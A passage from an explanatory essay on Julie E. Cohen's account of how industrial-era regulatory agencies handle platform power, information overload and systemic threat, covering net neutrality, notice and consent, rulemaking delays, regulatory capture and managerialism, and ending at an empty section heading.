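# Julie E. Cohen on the regulatory state in the information age

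## Cohen's argument about regulation and the information economy

Julie E. Cohen is a professor of law and technology at Georgetown University who studies how law, digital technology and economic power shape one another. She wrote *Between Truth and Power* (2019), a book on the legal foundations of the information economy. She argues that agencies which developed alongside railroads, factories and power companies cannot properly oversee firms whose business is data, software and platforms. She also holds that the regulatory state is already being rebuilt, and that the firms with the most at stake are helping to direct the process. She first made the argument in a law journal article, *The Regulatory State in the Information Age* (2016), and then in a chapter of the same name in the book. Since 2024, she and colleagues have drawn proposals from it through Georgetown's Redesigning the Governance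 Stack Project.

### What agencies do, and how industry bends them

Congress rarely settles the details of regulation. For example, it passes a statute that forbids "unfair" trade practices and gives an agency the power to decide what counts as unfair. The agency writes binding rules, investigates firms, and brings cases against those that break the rules. Lawyers call these agencies, together with the law that governs them, the administrative state.

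The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) is the main procedural statute for federal agencies. An agency that wants to make an ordinary rule starts by publishing a proposal and naming the legal authority behind it. Anyone may then send written comments. The agency has to consider the comments, and it publishes the final rule with a statement of its reasons. People or firms harmed by the rule can then challenge it in court. Judges will set the rule aside if the agency went beyond its statute, skipped a required step, or acted in a way the APA calls "arbitrary" or "capricious", which usually means that the agency ignored important evidence or could not explain its choice.

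The comment stage exists because officials miss things. In Democracy's *Regulating the Digital Economy*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes that they may, for example, overlook a rule's effect on small businesses, rely on out-of-date science, or forget that what makes sense in Los Angeles may do harm in Boise. Yet the "old procedures" in Cohen's argument were never a single fixed routine, since for decades after 1946 many agencies made little use of the comment procedure and set policy by deciding individual cases instead.

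Regulatory capture occurs when regulation bends toward the interests of the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on a company for their facts, hope to work there one day, or hear from its lawyers far more often than from anyone else. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse describes an old contest between powerful interests that want government to do their will and a public that counts on government for protection from them. His account appears in the foreword to *Rethinking Admin Law* (2019), a defence of regulatory agencies by the American Constitution Society, a progressive legal group.

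### The argument in four premises

Cohen's 2016 argument, with the fuller statements she gave parts of it later, comes down to four premises.

1. Regulatory institutions take their shape from the economy in which they grew up. Cohen calls legal institutions "artefactual" in two senses. Procedural rules fix which matters a court or an agency may take up and what it may do about them. Older ideas about the rule of law also persist inside these institutions, such as the presumption that an agency may use its discretion only under a formal grant of power and subject to judges. Both make some reforms hard to carry out and others hard to imagine.

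2. The economy has moved from industrial to informational production. Here Cohen relies on the sociologist Manuel Castells, whose account Amy Kapczynski, in *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020), summarises. In the industrial era, gains in productivity came mainly from new sources of energy. Now they come from generating and processing knowledge, even in manufacturing, where profit increasingly depends on branding and just-in-time logistics. Informational capitalism is Cohen's name, after Castells, for an economy in which profit comes largely from controlling and processing information.

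3. The inherited mandates and procedures therefore fit badly. Cohen names three problems that have confounded existing regimes: platform power, infoglut (an unmanageable volume of information) and systemic threat.

4. Fights over what agencies may do, and over how they should work, are moves in a larger struggle over what will replace the industrial-era model. Powerful firms take part in that struggle and shape the result.

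The third premise does not follow from the first two unless agencies also fail to adapt, and at least one, the Food and Drug Administration, did adapt. Since the 1960s, drug companies have had to produce data on their products before selling them in the United States. Kapczynski, a Yale law professor, counts pharmaceuticals among the earliest information-intensive industries and points out that the market thrived under this regime because regulators solved information problems that an unregulated market could not. She offers the example against people who see regulation only as coercion. It is also evidence against applying Cohen's argument to every agency, since the FDA is as much a product of the industrial era as any other. One could reply that a pill stays the same after approval, while a large platform firm can revise its software continually and run millions of experiments on its users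 in a day.

Cohen does not think the answer is to restore the older agencies. She and the law professor Ari Waldman make this explicit in their *Introduction* to a later collection on regulatory managerialism, which means running public regulation by the methods and priorities of corporate management. They write that managerial methods have displaced much of the industrial-era toolkit, but that this toolkit was itself "ill equipped" for informational harms, so simply undoing the changes would not work.

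### Polanyi's history and the place of chapter 6

Cohen takes her historical model from Karl Polanyi, whose *The Great Transformation* (1944) describes industrial capitalism as a double movement. Markets expanded to cover land, labour and money, and removed exchange from the control of local communities. People then resisted and built protections. On this reading, factory laws, social insurance and regulatory agencies are all part of the second movement.

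Cohen adapts the first half of Polanyi's story directly. Polanyi saw exchange move from the local community to "the market", and Cohen sees it moving again, from the market to information platforms. Her book's conclusion, "Countermovements, Now and Then", draws on the second half of the story.

Scholars disagree about whether a countermovement is under way. *Platform power and regulatory politics* (2022), by John Cioffi, Martin Kenney and John Zysman, describes a shift from a minimalist regime to more interventionist policy and interprets it as a Polanyian double movement. The philosopher Nancy Fraser is more doubtful about the parallel. In *A Triple Movement*, she grants that the present crisis resembles that of the 1930s in structure, but finds the political response strikingly different. In Polanyi's period, parties and social movements lined up on either side of a simple divide. Cohen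 makes no forecast. In an essay for a symposium in memory of the law scholar Joel Reidenberg, Cohen (2021) wrote only that "we still have choices to make" about the legal institutions of the information economy.

Chapter 6, on regulation, is in Part Two of the book, "Patterns of Institutional Change", with chapters on courts, transnational governance and fundamental rights. It builds on Part One, which deals with who gains and who loses legal entitlements in the information economy. Cohen contends that these entitlements incline regulators toward particular views of which corporate conduct calls for a response at all, so that officials may have absorbed the industry's sense of what is normal before any lobbyist contacts them.

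Cohen's description of the newer kinds of oversight as informal and expert-led is almost the same in the 2016 article and the 2019 chapter, but her explanation expanded. In the 2016 abstract, she attributes the pressure on regulation to the change in the economy and criticizes the new models as opaque and prone to capture. A year later, in *Law for the Platform Economy*, Cohen (2017) argued that legal institutions, including regulatory ones, had "systematically facilitated" the rise of platforms. By 2019 she had added managerialism, which she ties closely to the neoliberal project of bringing market techniques into government. This diagnosis is harsher than saying that regulation fits the new economy badly, because it treats the agencies' own methods as part of the problem.

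### Did the industrial economy make the agencies?

The history of American regulation provides good evidence for the first premise. Strauss (2021) recounts how the states set up public utility commissions to control electric and telephone companies and rural railroads, and Congress created bodies such as the Interstate Commerce Commission outside the ordinary executive departments. Administrative law emerged as a separate subject at the start of the twentieth century in response to these changes. The historian William Novak, in *American Antimonopoly and the Rise of Regulated Industries Law*, traces the same body of law to a reform movement for the "social control" of corporations. Reformers began with utilities and generalised principles from them, such as the duty to serve every customer without discrimination.

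Not all historians accept this dating. In *Regulatory History by the Book*, Richard R. John says Novak makes an "audacious claim" that the administrative state was a new response to the Civil War and the industrial corporation, and notes that a growing number of revisionists place its origins before 1866. If they are right, industry did not create the administrative state. That would not undermine Cohen's argument, which requires only that industrial problems set the mandates and practices of the agencies now in question, as they clearly did for the utility commissions.

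A second complication is the direction of influence. Novak, in *Law and the Social Control of American Capitalism*, describes the capitalism that took form between 1877 and 1932 as "more state and policy centered" than what came before. On this account, regulators helped make the industrial economy they were responding to. The premise therefore works better as a claim about mutual influence, and Cohen herself writes in the book that legal and economic change are "inextricably related".

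### How far do powerful firms shape the result?

Cohen bases her fourth premise on the legal sociologist Marc Galanter, who observed in 1974 that the "haves" tend to come out ahead in court because they are repeat players. A company that faces the same question in hundreds of cases can settle the ones it might lose and fight the one most likely to yield a helpful precedent, while a person who sues once just wants to win. Cohen extends this argument to regulatory proceedings and government relations, where platform firms, data brokers and financial companies have refined their strategies over many rounds. In *Introduction: Information Platforms and the Law* she calls legal institutions "arenas" in which interested parties fight over what counts as normal activity or harm.

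Google's conduct, as Kapczynski reports it, fits the description well. In 2003, after a website accused Google of maliciously demoting it, a federal court in Oklahoma held that the company's search rankings were opinions protected by the First Amendment. Google later commissioned a white paper defending constitutional protection for search results, which a law journal published in 2012, and it has repeatedly made this argument in court. It also lobbied for trade agreements that would limit governments' power to restrict data flows, and recent agreements contain such limits. Google's lobbying probably influenced them, though the sequence of events alone is not enough to establish how much of the text resulted from it.

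But some of the arguments most useful to large companies came from people who had no wish to help them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, brought the first case in which a court treated software as protected speech, to defend an academic against export controls on encryption. Cohen was a lead professor on a brief arguing that a ban on software for bypassing copy protection violated the First Amendment. Kapczynski, who moved in the same circles, admits that scholars like her helped to consolidate private power, or at least failed to contest it. The fourth premise therefore holds as a claim that the firms had an advantage, though it would be too strong to say that they produced the outcome alone.

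### Zuboff and the question of lawlessness

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, published *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* in the same year as Cohen's book and reached many more readers. She argues that firms such as Google take human experience as free raw material, turn it into data, and sell predictions of what people will do. In her account, they succeeded by moving into areas the law did not yet cover, and she calls "lawlessness" a critical factor in their success.

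In her review, Cohen called Zuboff's book "a descriptive tour de force and a theoretical triumph". But she rejected this part of the account, writing that the relationship between surveillance capitalism and law was "far more complex and far more productive" than Zuboff allowed.

Nobody formally owns personal data, but Cohen argues that letting the first collector keep what it gathers is already a legal regime, much like the public domain in copyright. Companies then use contract terms, trade secrecy and technical control of their own systems to shut others out, until they hold something close to property. The Federal Trade Commission helped them by taking a narrow view of unfair practices, which allowed data harvesting wherever a company could show notice and consent, however long the privacy policy.

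Cohen and Zuboff differ partly in emphasis, since Zuboff does mention the First Amendment and the statute that shields websites from liability for what users post. They differ more in the remedies their accounts imply. If firms grew powerful outside the law, the remedy is to extend the law to them, but if legislators, judges and agencies helped build that power, someone has to change particular rules, including rules the agencies themselves made.

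### What Kapczynski accepts and what she faults

Kapczynski reviewed the two books together and sided with Cohen. She accepts the broader frame of informational capitalism because it includes monopoly, labour and inequality, which Zuboff largely leaves out, and she calls Cohen's account the "most panoptic" available. She also accepts Cohen's view that informal, market-minded regulation made oversight more opaque and gave economic power new ways to influence it.

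Kapczynski praises the book but finds it "extremely dense" and its basic points about method unoriginal. She also objects that Cohen never defines power, even though it is a central concern of the book, and finds gaps in the legal history. She argues that platforms could not have gained their present control over data without court decisions that upheld click-to-agree contracts, or without the long expansion of trade secrecy law, which once narrowly protected formulas and the like but now covers almost any valuable confidential information.

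Kapczynski's main criticism is that Cohen gives too little attention to the use of law to put market arrangements beyond the reach of democratic majorities, which Kapczynski, following the historian Quinn Slobodian, calls encasement. Kapczynski describes three forms of it, all of which Cohen mentions only briefly.

Property, free speech and trade law can all limit how governments regulate companies' information and software. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Takings Clause, so the government may have to pay if it discloses one. A federal appeals court went further in 2002 and struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies give regulators their full lists of ingredients, which the state could publish if doing so could benefit public health. Kapczynski observes that if all software is speech, Volkswagen would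 have had a constitutional argument against an order to patch the diesel cars it had designed to exceed emissions limits. Canada and other countries have required companies to keep some sensitive data, such as health records, on local servers, but the revised North American trade agreement forbids such requirements.

Cohen's diagnosis points to a need for better regulatory mandates and institutions. But Kapczynski's cases suggest that a regulator with both could still lose in court if it ordered a company to disclose how its algorithm works, because the algorithm is a trade secret.

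## Three problems that agencies handle badly: platform power, information overload and systemic threat

Even a regulator that could win in court would need to know what to look for. Agencies already had a concept close to each of Cohen's three problems, and her argument depends on how much each problem differs from that older concept.

### Platform power

Cohen defines platform power as the power "to link facially separate markets and/or to constrain participation in markets" through technical protocols, which are rules that a system enforces through its design, such as the conditions an app must meet before it will run on an iPhone. Market power, the older concept, is a seller's ability to keep prices above the competitive level without losing too many customers. To measure it, a competition authority first defines a market, commonly by asking whether a single seller of a group of products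 could profitably raise prices by about 5 percent. If too many buyers would switch to other products, the market must be wider than that group.

This test works badly for platforms, which serve at least two groups of users and set terms for each separately. Google charges people nothing to search and earns its money from advertisers, and a 5 percent increase in a price of zero is still zero. Cohen concludes that price is an unreliable sign of a platform's market power. She adds that regulators' usual distinction between expanding into a rival's business and expanding into a supplier's applies poorly to platforms.

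Cohen compares platforms with the Sears, Roebuck catalogue, which in the early twentieth century could bring a manufacturer's goods to customers across the United States. Many manufacturers turned Sears down because it wanted large quantities or because they feared a boycott by local shops, and they could still make a living. A seller who rejects the terms of Amazon, Google, Apple and the card networks today may struggle to reach any customers.

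### The net neutrality case

Cohen's longest example is net neutrality, the principle that companies selling internet access should not favour some websites or services over others. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates these companies under a statute that Congress last overhauled in 1996, when the commercial internet was new. The statute separates telecommunications services from information services. Providers of telecommunications services are "common carriers" and must connect every call without blocking or favouring any, a duty that providers of information services don't have.

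The FCC first classified cable broadband as an information service and later tried to impose net neutrality rules on it. A federal appeals court struck down the main rules in 2014 because the statute did not allow such rules for information services. In 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband providers as common carriers and issued new rules.

That gave the agency its authority, but the telephone model was still a poor fit. Access providers treat some traffic differently for good reasons, such as stopping spam or protecting the network, but they have also slowed or prioritised traffic for their own benefit. A neutrality rule has to distinguish between the two. Cohen points out that the statute contains no guidance on how to do so, and that the complexity creates openings for companies to seek favourable treatment.

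Zero rating is the part of the dispute that comes closest to Cohen's definition of platform power. Under zero rating, a wireless company does not count the use of certain apps toward a customer's data allowance. Customers pay less, which matters most to the poorest, and the company gains influence over which apps succeed by linking the market for internet access to the market for apps. A regulator who looked only at the price of access would probably conclude that zero rating is good for customers.

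Cohen's more basic complaint is that the rules applied to broadband and wireless providers but not to platforms such as Facebook and Twitter, which also shape what people see. She grants that this distinction may make sense for deciding who provides telecommunications, but finds it "arbitrary and laughable" for deciding who should owe the public a basic duty of nondiscrimination. No agency had authority over all of these companies. Google could even present itself as a supplicant asking for fair access to connection points for its fibre network, although the dominant platforms already had what amounted to fast lanes.

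The FCC repealed the 2015 net neutrality rules in 2017 and adopted similar ones in 2024. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the 2024 rules, holding that broadband is an information service under the statute. Courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, which had allowed the FCC to reverse its position. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024), so the Sixth Circuit interpreted the statute itself. Unless the Supreme Court disagrees, national net neutrality rules now need a new statute, though California and some other states have their own rules.

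The ruling strengthens Cohen's point about outdated statutes. It is weaker evidence that agencies cannot understand the information economy, since the FCC knew what it wanted and wrote rules to achieve it three times. Party politics also explains the reversals of 2017 and 2024 at least as well as any mismatch between law and technology. A statute that covered Facebook would face another obstacle, because in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court described a platform's curation of its feed as protected expression.

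### Uber and the definition of a taxi

Some companies escape regulation more simply, by claiming that it doesn't cover them. Labour and transport laws often apply only to an "employer" or a "taxi" service, and Uber and Lyft said they were neither, describing themselves as information businesses that matched freelance drivers with passengers. Cohen responds that their agreements with drivers covered matters more usual in an employment contract. She considers these disputes among the least complicated that platforms have caused.

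The European Union's highest court readily ruled in 2017 that Uber provides a transport service. The issue was harder to settle in California, where Uber and other companies spent about $200 million on a successful 2020 ballot measure that let them treat their drivers as contractors. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach, in *The Song Remains the Same*, had predicted a more cooperative outcome, in which such businesses would welcome government engagement and regulators would accept creative solutions. The California measure was a compromise that gave drivers some new benefits, but the companies proposed it themselves.

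### Can competition law adapt?

Competition authorities may only need better methods. Cohen partly accepted this in 2017, when she wrote that European regulators had made more progress than American ones. The European Commission had just fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, a clear case of using one market to gain an advantage in another.

American courts have since both helped and hindered competition cases against platforms. In 2024, nearly four years after the case was filed, a federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, even though searching is free. But in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court adapted competition law to two-sided businesses in a way that made it harder to use against them. It held that anyone challenging a card network's rules must show harm across merchants and cardholders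 taken together, so proof that merchants paid more was not enough.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *From Private Bads to Public Goods* recommends building on an older set of tools, the public utility tradition that Novak traces, which imposed a duty to serve everyone and limited prices and business models. Nineteenth-century reformers worried about Jay Gould's control of the telegraph, and therefore of information, as well as about better-known concentrations of economic power. On this view, platform power is less new than Cohen suggests, and the missing element is a statute that applies familiar duties to new companies.

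Cohen could accept much of that, since she wants Congress to give the FCC a broader mandate. But she offers no measure of platform power comparable to the 5 percent test. A supermarket that sells its own brand of cereal next to Kellogg's also links two markets, and a regulator could not tell from her definition how much linking is too much.

### Infoglut and the limits of consent

Cohen defines infoglut as "unmanageably voluminous, mediated information flows that create information overload". "Mediated" means that somebody, usually a platform, selects and arranges what reaches people. The older concept is information asymmetry, in which a seller knows more than a buyer. Regulators usually respond to asymmetry by making the seller disclose what it knows.

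Disclosure helps when information is scarce and hard to obtain, because one more fact can then change a decision. Cohen argues that information on platforms is abundant, yet the information asymmetry persists. A company can comply with a disclosure requirement by revealing an unwelcome practice on page 30 of a document that almost nobody opens.

American privacy regulation relies heavily on this kind of disclosure, called notice and consent. The company publishes a policy, the user clicks to agree, and the law treats the click as a choice. When Google launched a social network called Buzz in 2010, it used people's Gmail contacts to fill in profiles that anyone could see. It paid $8.5 million to settle the resulting claims and promised to educate users better and redesign how it obtained consent, but it did not agree to stop the disputed practices entirely. Cohen reports that observers widely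 believe such settlements have changed almost nothing about how companies handle personal data.

Disclosure would still be inadequate if users read every word, because platforms can directly influence what they pay attention to and vary an offer according to what the platforms have inferred about each customer. Two people may see different prices or versions of the same service, so there may be no single offer for a disclosure to describe.

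Infoglut also affects regulators. An agency that enforces laws against discrimination in lending or housing has to detect and prove that discrimination. Cohen notes that this becomes harder when lenders rely on complex algorithms that look for patterns in masses of data reflecting existing inequality. A rule against using an applicant's race may achieve little, because a postcode and a shopping history can stand in for it. Sending the agency all of the data would overload it too, unless it also had the staff and tools to analyse them.

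Defenders of disclosure reply that most of it is badly designed. Notice does not need words, since the click of a phone camera alerts people nearby that someone has taken a picture. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to show one short prompt asking permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most American users refused, and Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Consent can evidently work when the question is brief and refusing takes one tap.

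Cohen's account helps to explain why companies seldom ask in this way, but it leaves open whether a regulator could make them do so. Apple could make them because it controls what runs on its phones, which is platform power in Cohen's sense. In 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it had set up the system.

### Systemic threat

The third problem is what Cohen calls "nascent, probabilistically-defined harm to be realized at some point in the future". The older concept is injury, a loss that someone has already suffered and can trace to a cause. Cohen (2019) lists several inherited presumptions of the legal system in *Patterns of Institutional Change*, the introduction to the second part of her book. One is that courts cannot investigate complaints or give advisory opinions, so they wait for somebody to bring them a dispute.

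Data breaches show what this can miss. In 2015 the health insurer Anthem disclosed that hackers had taken the records of nearly 79 million people. Cohen reports that a judge limited the lawsuit to customers who had paid for credit monitoring or said they had spent their own time on it. Everyone else had only a higher chance of becoming a victim later. Cohen cites the case to show how courts narrow class actions. She doesn't call the breach a systemic threat, but it fits her definition well.

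The difficulty is partly arithmetical. Suppose that 3 percent of people suffer identity fraud over some period, and that a breach affecting ten million people raises the figure to 4 percent. There will be 400,000 victims instead of 300,000, so the breach has caused 100,000 frauds. But without other evidence, the chance that the breach caused any one victim's fraud is one in four. Civil courts normally require a cause to be more likely than not, so every victim could lose.

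Agencies have somewhat more freedom. The Federal Trade Commission may act against a practice that is "likely to cause" substantial injury, and it applied that standard to LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed a file on about 9,300 people on a file-sharing network. No one could show that any of them had been harmed. The agency's administrative judge dismissed the case in 2015, finding that harm was possible but not likely. The commissioners reversed that decision in 2016, reasoning that a low probability can be enough if the potential injury is large. In 2018 an appeals court threw out their order as too vague to enforce, without deciding what "likely" means.

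If a low probability of disaster is enough to justify regulation, though, a regulator can raise false alarms and defend almost any measure by imagining a large enough disaster. Congress took this risk after the 2008 financial crisis, when it let a council of financial regulators place a company under stricter supervision if its distress could threaten the whole system. The council chose the insurer MetLife in 2014. A federal judge overturned the decision in 2016, in part because the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into trouble or considered what the extra supervision would cost the company.

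Those are reasonable questions for any regulator, but they are hardest to answer for the threats that matter most. A drug regulator can estimate side effects from trials on thousands of patients, but there is no such data for a disaster that has never happened. If it never comes, nobody can be sure whether the regulator prevented it or was wrong to expect it.

Cohen knows that officials can abuse talk of threats. In *Open Networks and Closed Circuits*, Cohen (2019) discusses the power of governments and others to block information, and criticises expansive accounts of existential threat that serve to justify broad countermeasures. Yet her own definition of systemic threat has no minimum probability and does not settle who should estimate how likely a threat is. It describes a kind of harm that agencies neglect, but gives them no way to tell a sound warning from an inflated one.

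### A comparison with European law

The European Union has since passed three laws on problems much like these. Cohen's article and book predate all three, and she does not make this comparison herself.

The Digital Markets Act addresses platform power using numerical thresholds, which avoid much of the work of defining markets. The European Commission presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service such as an app store with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of rivals, which is close to a ban on one way of linking markets. *Platform power and regulatory politics* interpreted the draft law as part of a shift from competition policy toward broader regulation. The EU still has no single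 regulator for everyone who shapes access to information, since national telecoms authorities enforce net neutrality against internet access providers under a separate 2015 law.

Europe has moved less far from notice and consent. Gatekeepers may combine personal data from different services if the user agrees, so how they ask matters a great deal. Meta asked users either to agree or to pay for a subscription, and in April 2025 the Commission fined it €200 million for not offering an equivalent but less personalised alternative. The Digital Services Act goes further on mediation itself, requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one way of ordering recommendations without profiling.

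That act also addresses something close to what Cohen calls systemic threat. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how their services might harm elections, public health or children, among other things, and reduce the risks they find. The AI Act places similar duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026.

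Neither law requires the regulator to wait for a proven injury. But user numbers and computing power measure size, which is only a rough guide to danger, and the company itself makes the first assessment of that danger.

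## How agencies fall behind and come to depend on industry expertise

An agency that lets companies assess their own risks needs the time and knowledge to check the results. Cohen thinks American agencies are often short of both, and her writings together suggest that the lack of time worsens the lack of knowledge. When a rule takes years to write, officials turn to quicker and looser methods. Those methods leave the details to companies and the specialists they hire, so officials learn less about the business they oversee and rely more on the specialists next time.

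### Why rules take years

Cohen, Edwards and colleagues call the first part of the problem "process paralysis" in *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (2025). They write that ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal and collects public comments, now takes four years on average.

The figure comes from a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report covered 139 major rules, but the average comes from only 16 that the auditors studied closely. The quickest took about a year and the slowest nearly 14. Without the slowest, the average would be about 3.3 years. Sixteen cases cannot represent the roughly 3,000 rules that agencies issue in a year, many of them routine, and they are too old to support a claim about how long rules take "now". In 2016 the advocacy group Public Citizen looked at a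 broader set of major rules, going back to 1995, and found an average of 2.4 years, which is still slow for a regulator of software.

Some of the delay comes from Congress. In 1975 and 1980 it added hearings and other steps to the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) procedure for making general rules on unfair and deceptive practices. The agency then issued very few such rules for decades and relied on settlements with individual companies, which is good evidence for the first link in the chain. Its recent attempt to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up shows why officials might avoid making such rules. The FTC asked for comments in 2019, proposed the rule in 2023 and finished it in October 2024. In July 2025, days before companies had to comply, a federal appeals court struck it down because the agency had skipped a preliminary economic analysis.

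Organised resistance adds to the delay. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, and one college student had sent 7.7 million opposing repeal. The fakes probably didn't change the outcome, since the agency doesn't count comments as votes and its majority already favoured repeal, but they made it harder to find the comments that contained an argument.

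Companies also write comments to prepare for lawsuits. Judges usually consider only objections that somebody raised with the agency, so lawyers raise as many as possible at the comment stage. Cohen and colleagues cite *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), in which the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution plan because the agency had probably failed to answer a concern about what would happen if some states dropped out. Four justices dissented, partly because they doubted that any comment had raised the concern clearly. This tactic is hard to distinguish from the proper use of comments, since an objection that wins in court may also be right. The comment process also slows down an agency that wants to repeal a rule.

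Staffing, as well as procedure, helps explain why agencies fall behind. The FTC's staff fell from about 1,700 at the end of the 1970s to about 1,200 in the early 2020s, while the economy roughly tripled. But not all agencies have fallen behind. *Regulatory Monitors*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, traces how the largest federal regulators have steadily gained powers since the Civil War to collect documents and enter private premises without suspecting any wrongdoing. Bank regulators have staff who do this every day, but the FTC has no comparable staff of inspectors for technology companies. Cohen's account fits agencies like the FTC much better than it fits bank regulators.

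### Informal, expert-led and financialized oversight

In her 2016 article, Cohen describes the newer kinds of oversight as procedurally informal, dependent on networks of professional and technical experts who define the standards, and "financialized".

Cohen (2021), in *From Lex Informatica to the Control Revolution*, explains that agencies increasingly act informally, using guidance, statements of best practice and consent decrees in place of formal rules and definite enforcement orders. Guidance is an agency's published advice, which usually binds nobody. A consent decree is a settlement in which one company accepts conditions, and everyone else has to guess from it what the agency would want of them. The parties negotiate in private, so a consumer group usually sees only the result, while a company with specialist lawyers can take part and learn from the process.

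The European Union's AI Act illustrates the role of experts. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, among other things, and leaves private standards bodies to work out the technical details. Once the EU has endorsed a standard, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half of the members it identified on the main committee worked for companies or consultancies. Engineers from industry belong on such a committee because they know how the systems behave. But setting an acceptable error rate also means deciding who will suffer from the errors, and few of the people affected can spend years attending technical meetings.

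"Financialized" is harder to define. In her 2021 essay, Cohen uses it to describe complex performance metrics that gave managers and investors more power inside companies. The nearest equivalent in regulation is oversight through models and measures borrowed from finance. Large banks, for example, estimate their own possible losses with statistical models, and regulators supervise the models. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model that halved the measured risk of a trading unit, partly because of a spreadsheet error. The unit later lost about $6 billion. The bank's regulator had notice of the change but did not investigate. Outsiders could not have objected to the model because only the bank and its regulator had seen it, and the officials best able to question it had skills that banks pay well for.

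### From a legal duty to a checklist

Federal law forbids companies from deceiving consumers. Cohen and colleagues use this duty as one example of how a clear public value can lose force when it is put into practice on a computer screen.

The statute does not specify how large a cancel button must be. In practice, the company itself does much of the work of turning the duty into instructions for particular screens and data flows. Even careful instructions may fail. A program that tests many versions of a sign-up page and keeps the one that gains the most customers may select a misleading version, even though nobody at the company chose to mislead.

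Regulators rarely have the staff to check all this, so a market of businesses has developed between them and the companies they regulate. *Reclaiming Regulatory Intermediation for the Public* calls these businesses regulatory intermediaries and finds them in virtually every sector, developing standards, auditing and even enforcing. They can let an agency do more than its budget would permit, but they also have their own reasons to keep clients happy. A vendor sells software that records whether the company has a policy, has trained its staff and has held a review, and an auditor confirms the records. The agency receives a detailed report on the compliance programme but may learn very little from it about whether anyone was deceived.

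Facebook went through most of these stages. In 2011 the FTC accused it of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly sharing it. The settlement required a privacy programme and an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which concluded that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. But in December 2015, press reports had alerted Facebook that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was using data harvested from millions of its users.

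PwC may have done what the settlement required, which was to assess whether Facebook had reasonable controls. The informal route also had more force than Cohen's account might suggest. Violating an FTC order can lead to penalties that a first act of deception usually cannot, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating this one. But the FTC opened the investigation that led to the penalty after newspapers exposed the scandal in 2018, and the assessments had not revealed the problem to the agency.

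### Capture, deep capture and managerialism

Suppose an FTC official reads a reassuring assessment of this kind and closes the file. That decision has at least three possible explanations, which call for different remedies.

The official may hope for a job at the company, which would be ordinary capture. People often suspect capture after a disaster. The introduction to a Tobin Project volume on capture collects examples, including a columnist's charge that the agency overseeing offshore drilling had acted as a "rubber stamp" for BP before the 2010 Gulf oil spill. The volume's editors, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, set a stricter test that requires evidence that the industry acted deliberately to turn regulation away from the public interest, because an agency can also fail through bad luck or lack of money.

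An official with no such hopes may still sincerely believe that regulation stifles innovation. Companies with money to spare promote accounts of how legal institutions ought to work. Cohen calls this kind of influence "deep" capture, a term she takes from the legal scholars Jon Hanson and David Yosifon. Because it operates on ideology, it is very difficult to prove. An official may believe that a rule would stifle innovation because the industry spread the idea, or because the rule really would.

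The third official distrusts the company but still closes the file, because the agency works by reviewing assessments, which is a form of regulatory managerialism. In *Framing Regulatory Managerialism as an Object of Study and Strategic Displacement*, Cohen and Waldman (2023) argue that earlier scholars noticed the informality and privatisation but paid too little attention to the techniques themselves and the logic behind them. Managerial tools such as targets, audits and risk scores tend to turn questions about right conduct into questions about whether a process is running properly. This can happen without anyone bending the agency toward the industry's interests, so the usual protections against capture, such as limits on moving between government and industry jobs, would do little to stop it.

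Managerialism can also weaken officials' confidence. Cohen and colleagues describe a "culture of regulatory defeatism" in which regulators doubt their own ability to improve anything, citing Short's *Regulatory Managerialism as Gaslighting Government* (2023). Such doubt would help keep agencies dependent on industry, because officials who think they can't understand a technology have little reason to stop relying on people who say they do. This step in the argument has the least evidence. Testing it would require following the same officials over several years, or comparing agencies that rely heavily on outside auditors with similar ones that don't.

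### Technology owners inside government

Cohen's article "Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia" (2025) argues that some technology owners no longer just evade or influence agencies, but change the administrative state so that rulemaking moves into private hands. This summary follows Ignacio Cofone's review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship.

Cohen follows the political scientist Jeffrey Winters in defining oligarchy as the use of extreme personal wealth to gain systemic political advantage, which can happen in a democracy. The railroad owners of the nineteenth century had comparable fortunes, but Cohen argues that today's owners differ in what they control, including social networks and satellite systems that people, and sometimes governments, depend on to communicate. Many founders also hold special shares that protect them from other investors. Mark Zuckerberg,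 for example, controls most of the votes at Meta with a minority of its stock.

Jotwell's reviewer mentions political efforts presented as improvements in efficiency. The best known is Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, which he led in early 2025. That January, his company X announced a payments service, a type of business that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had just claimed new authority to supervise. In February, members of Musk's team entered the bureau, and its acting head ordered nearly all work to stop. A company owner who helps close an agency can escape its supervision without having to capture it.

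But Musk had this power because the president gave it to him. He left the government in May and fell out with the president within days. The episode could just as easily show a president using a rich ally as a rich man taking over the state. Cohen's thesis would be more convincing if the owners kept control of public functions under a president who opposed them. Satellite networks may test this, since a government that depends on one cannot replace it quickly.

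### The case for softer rules

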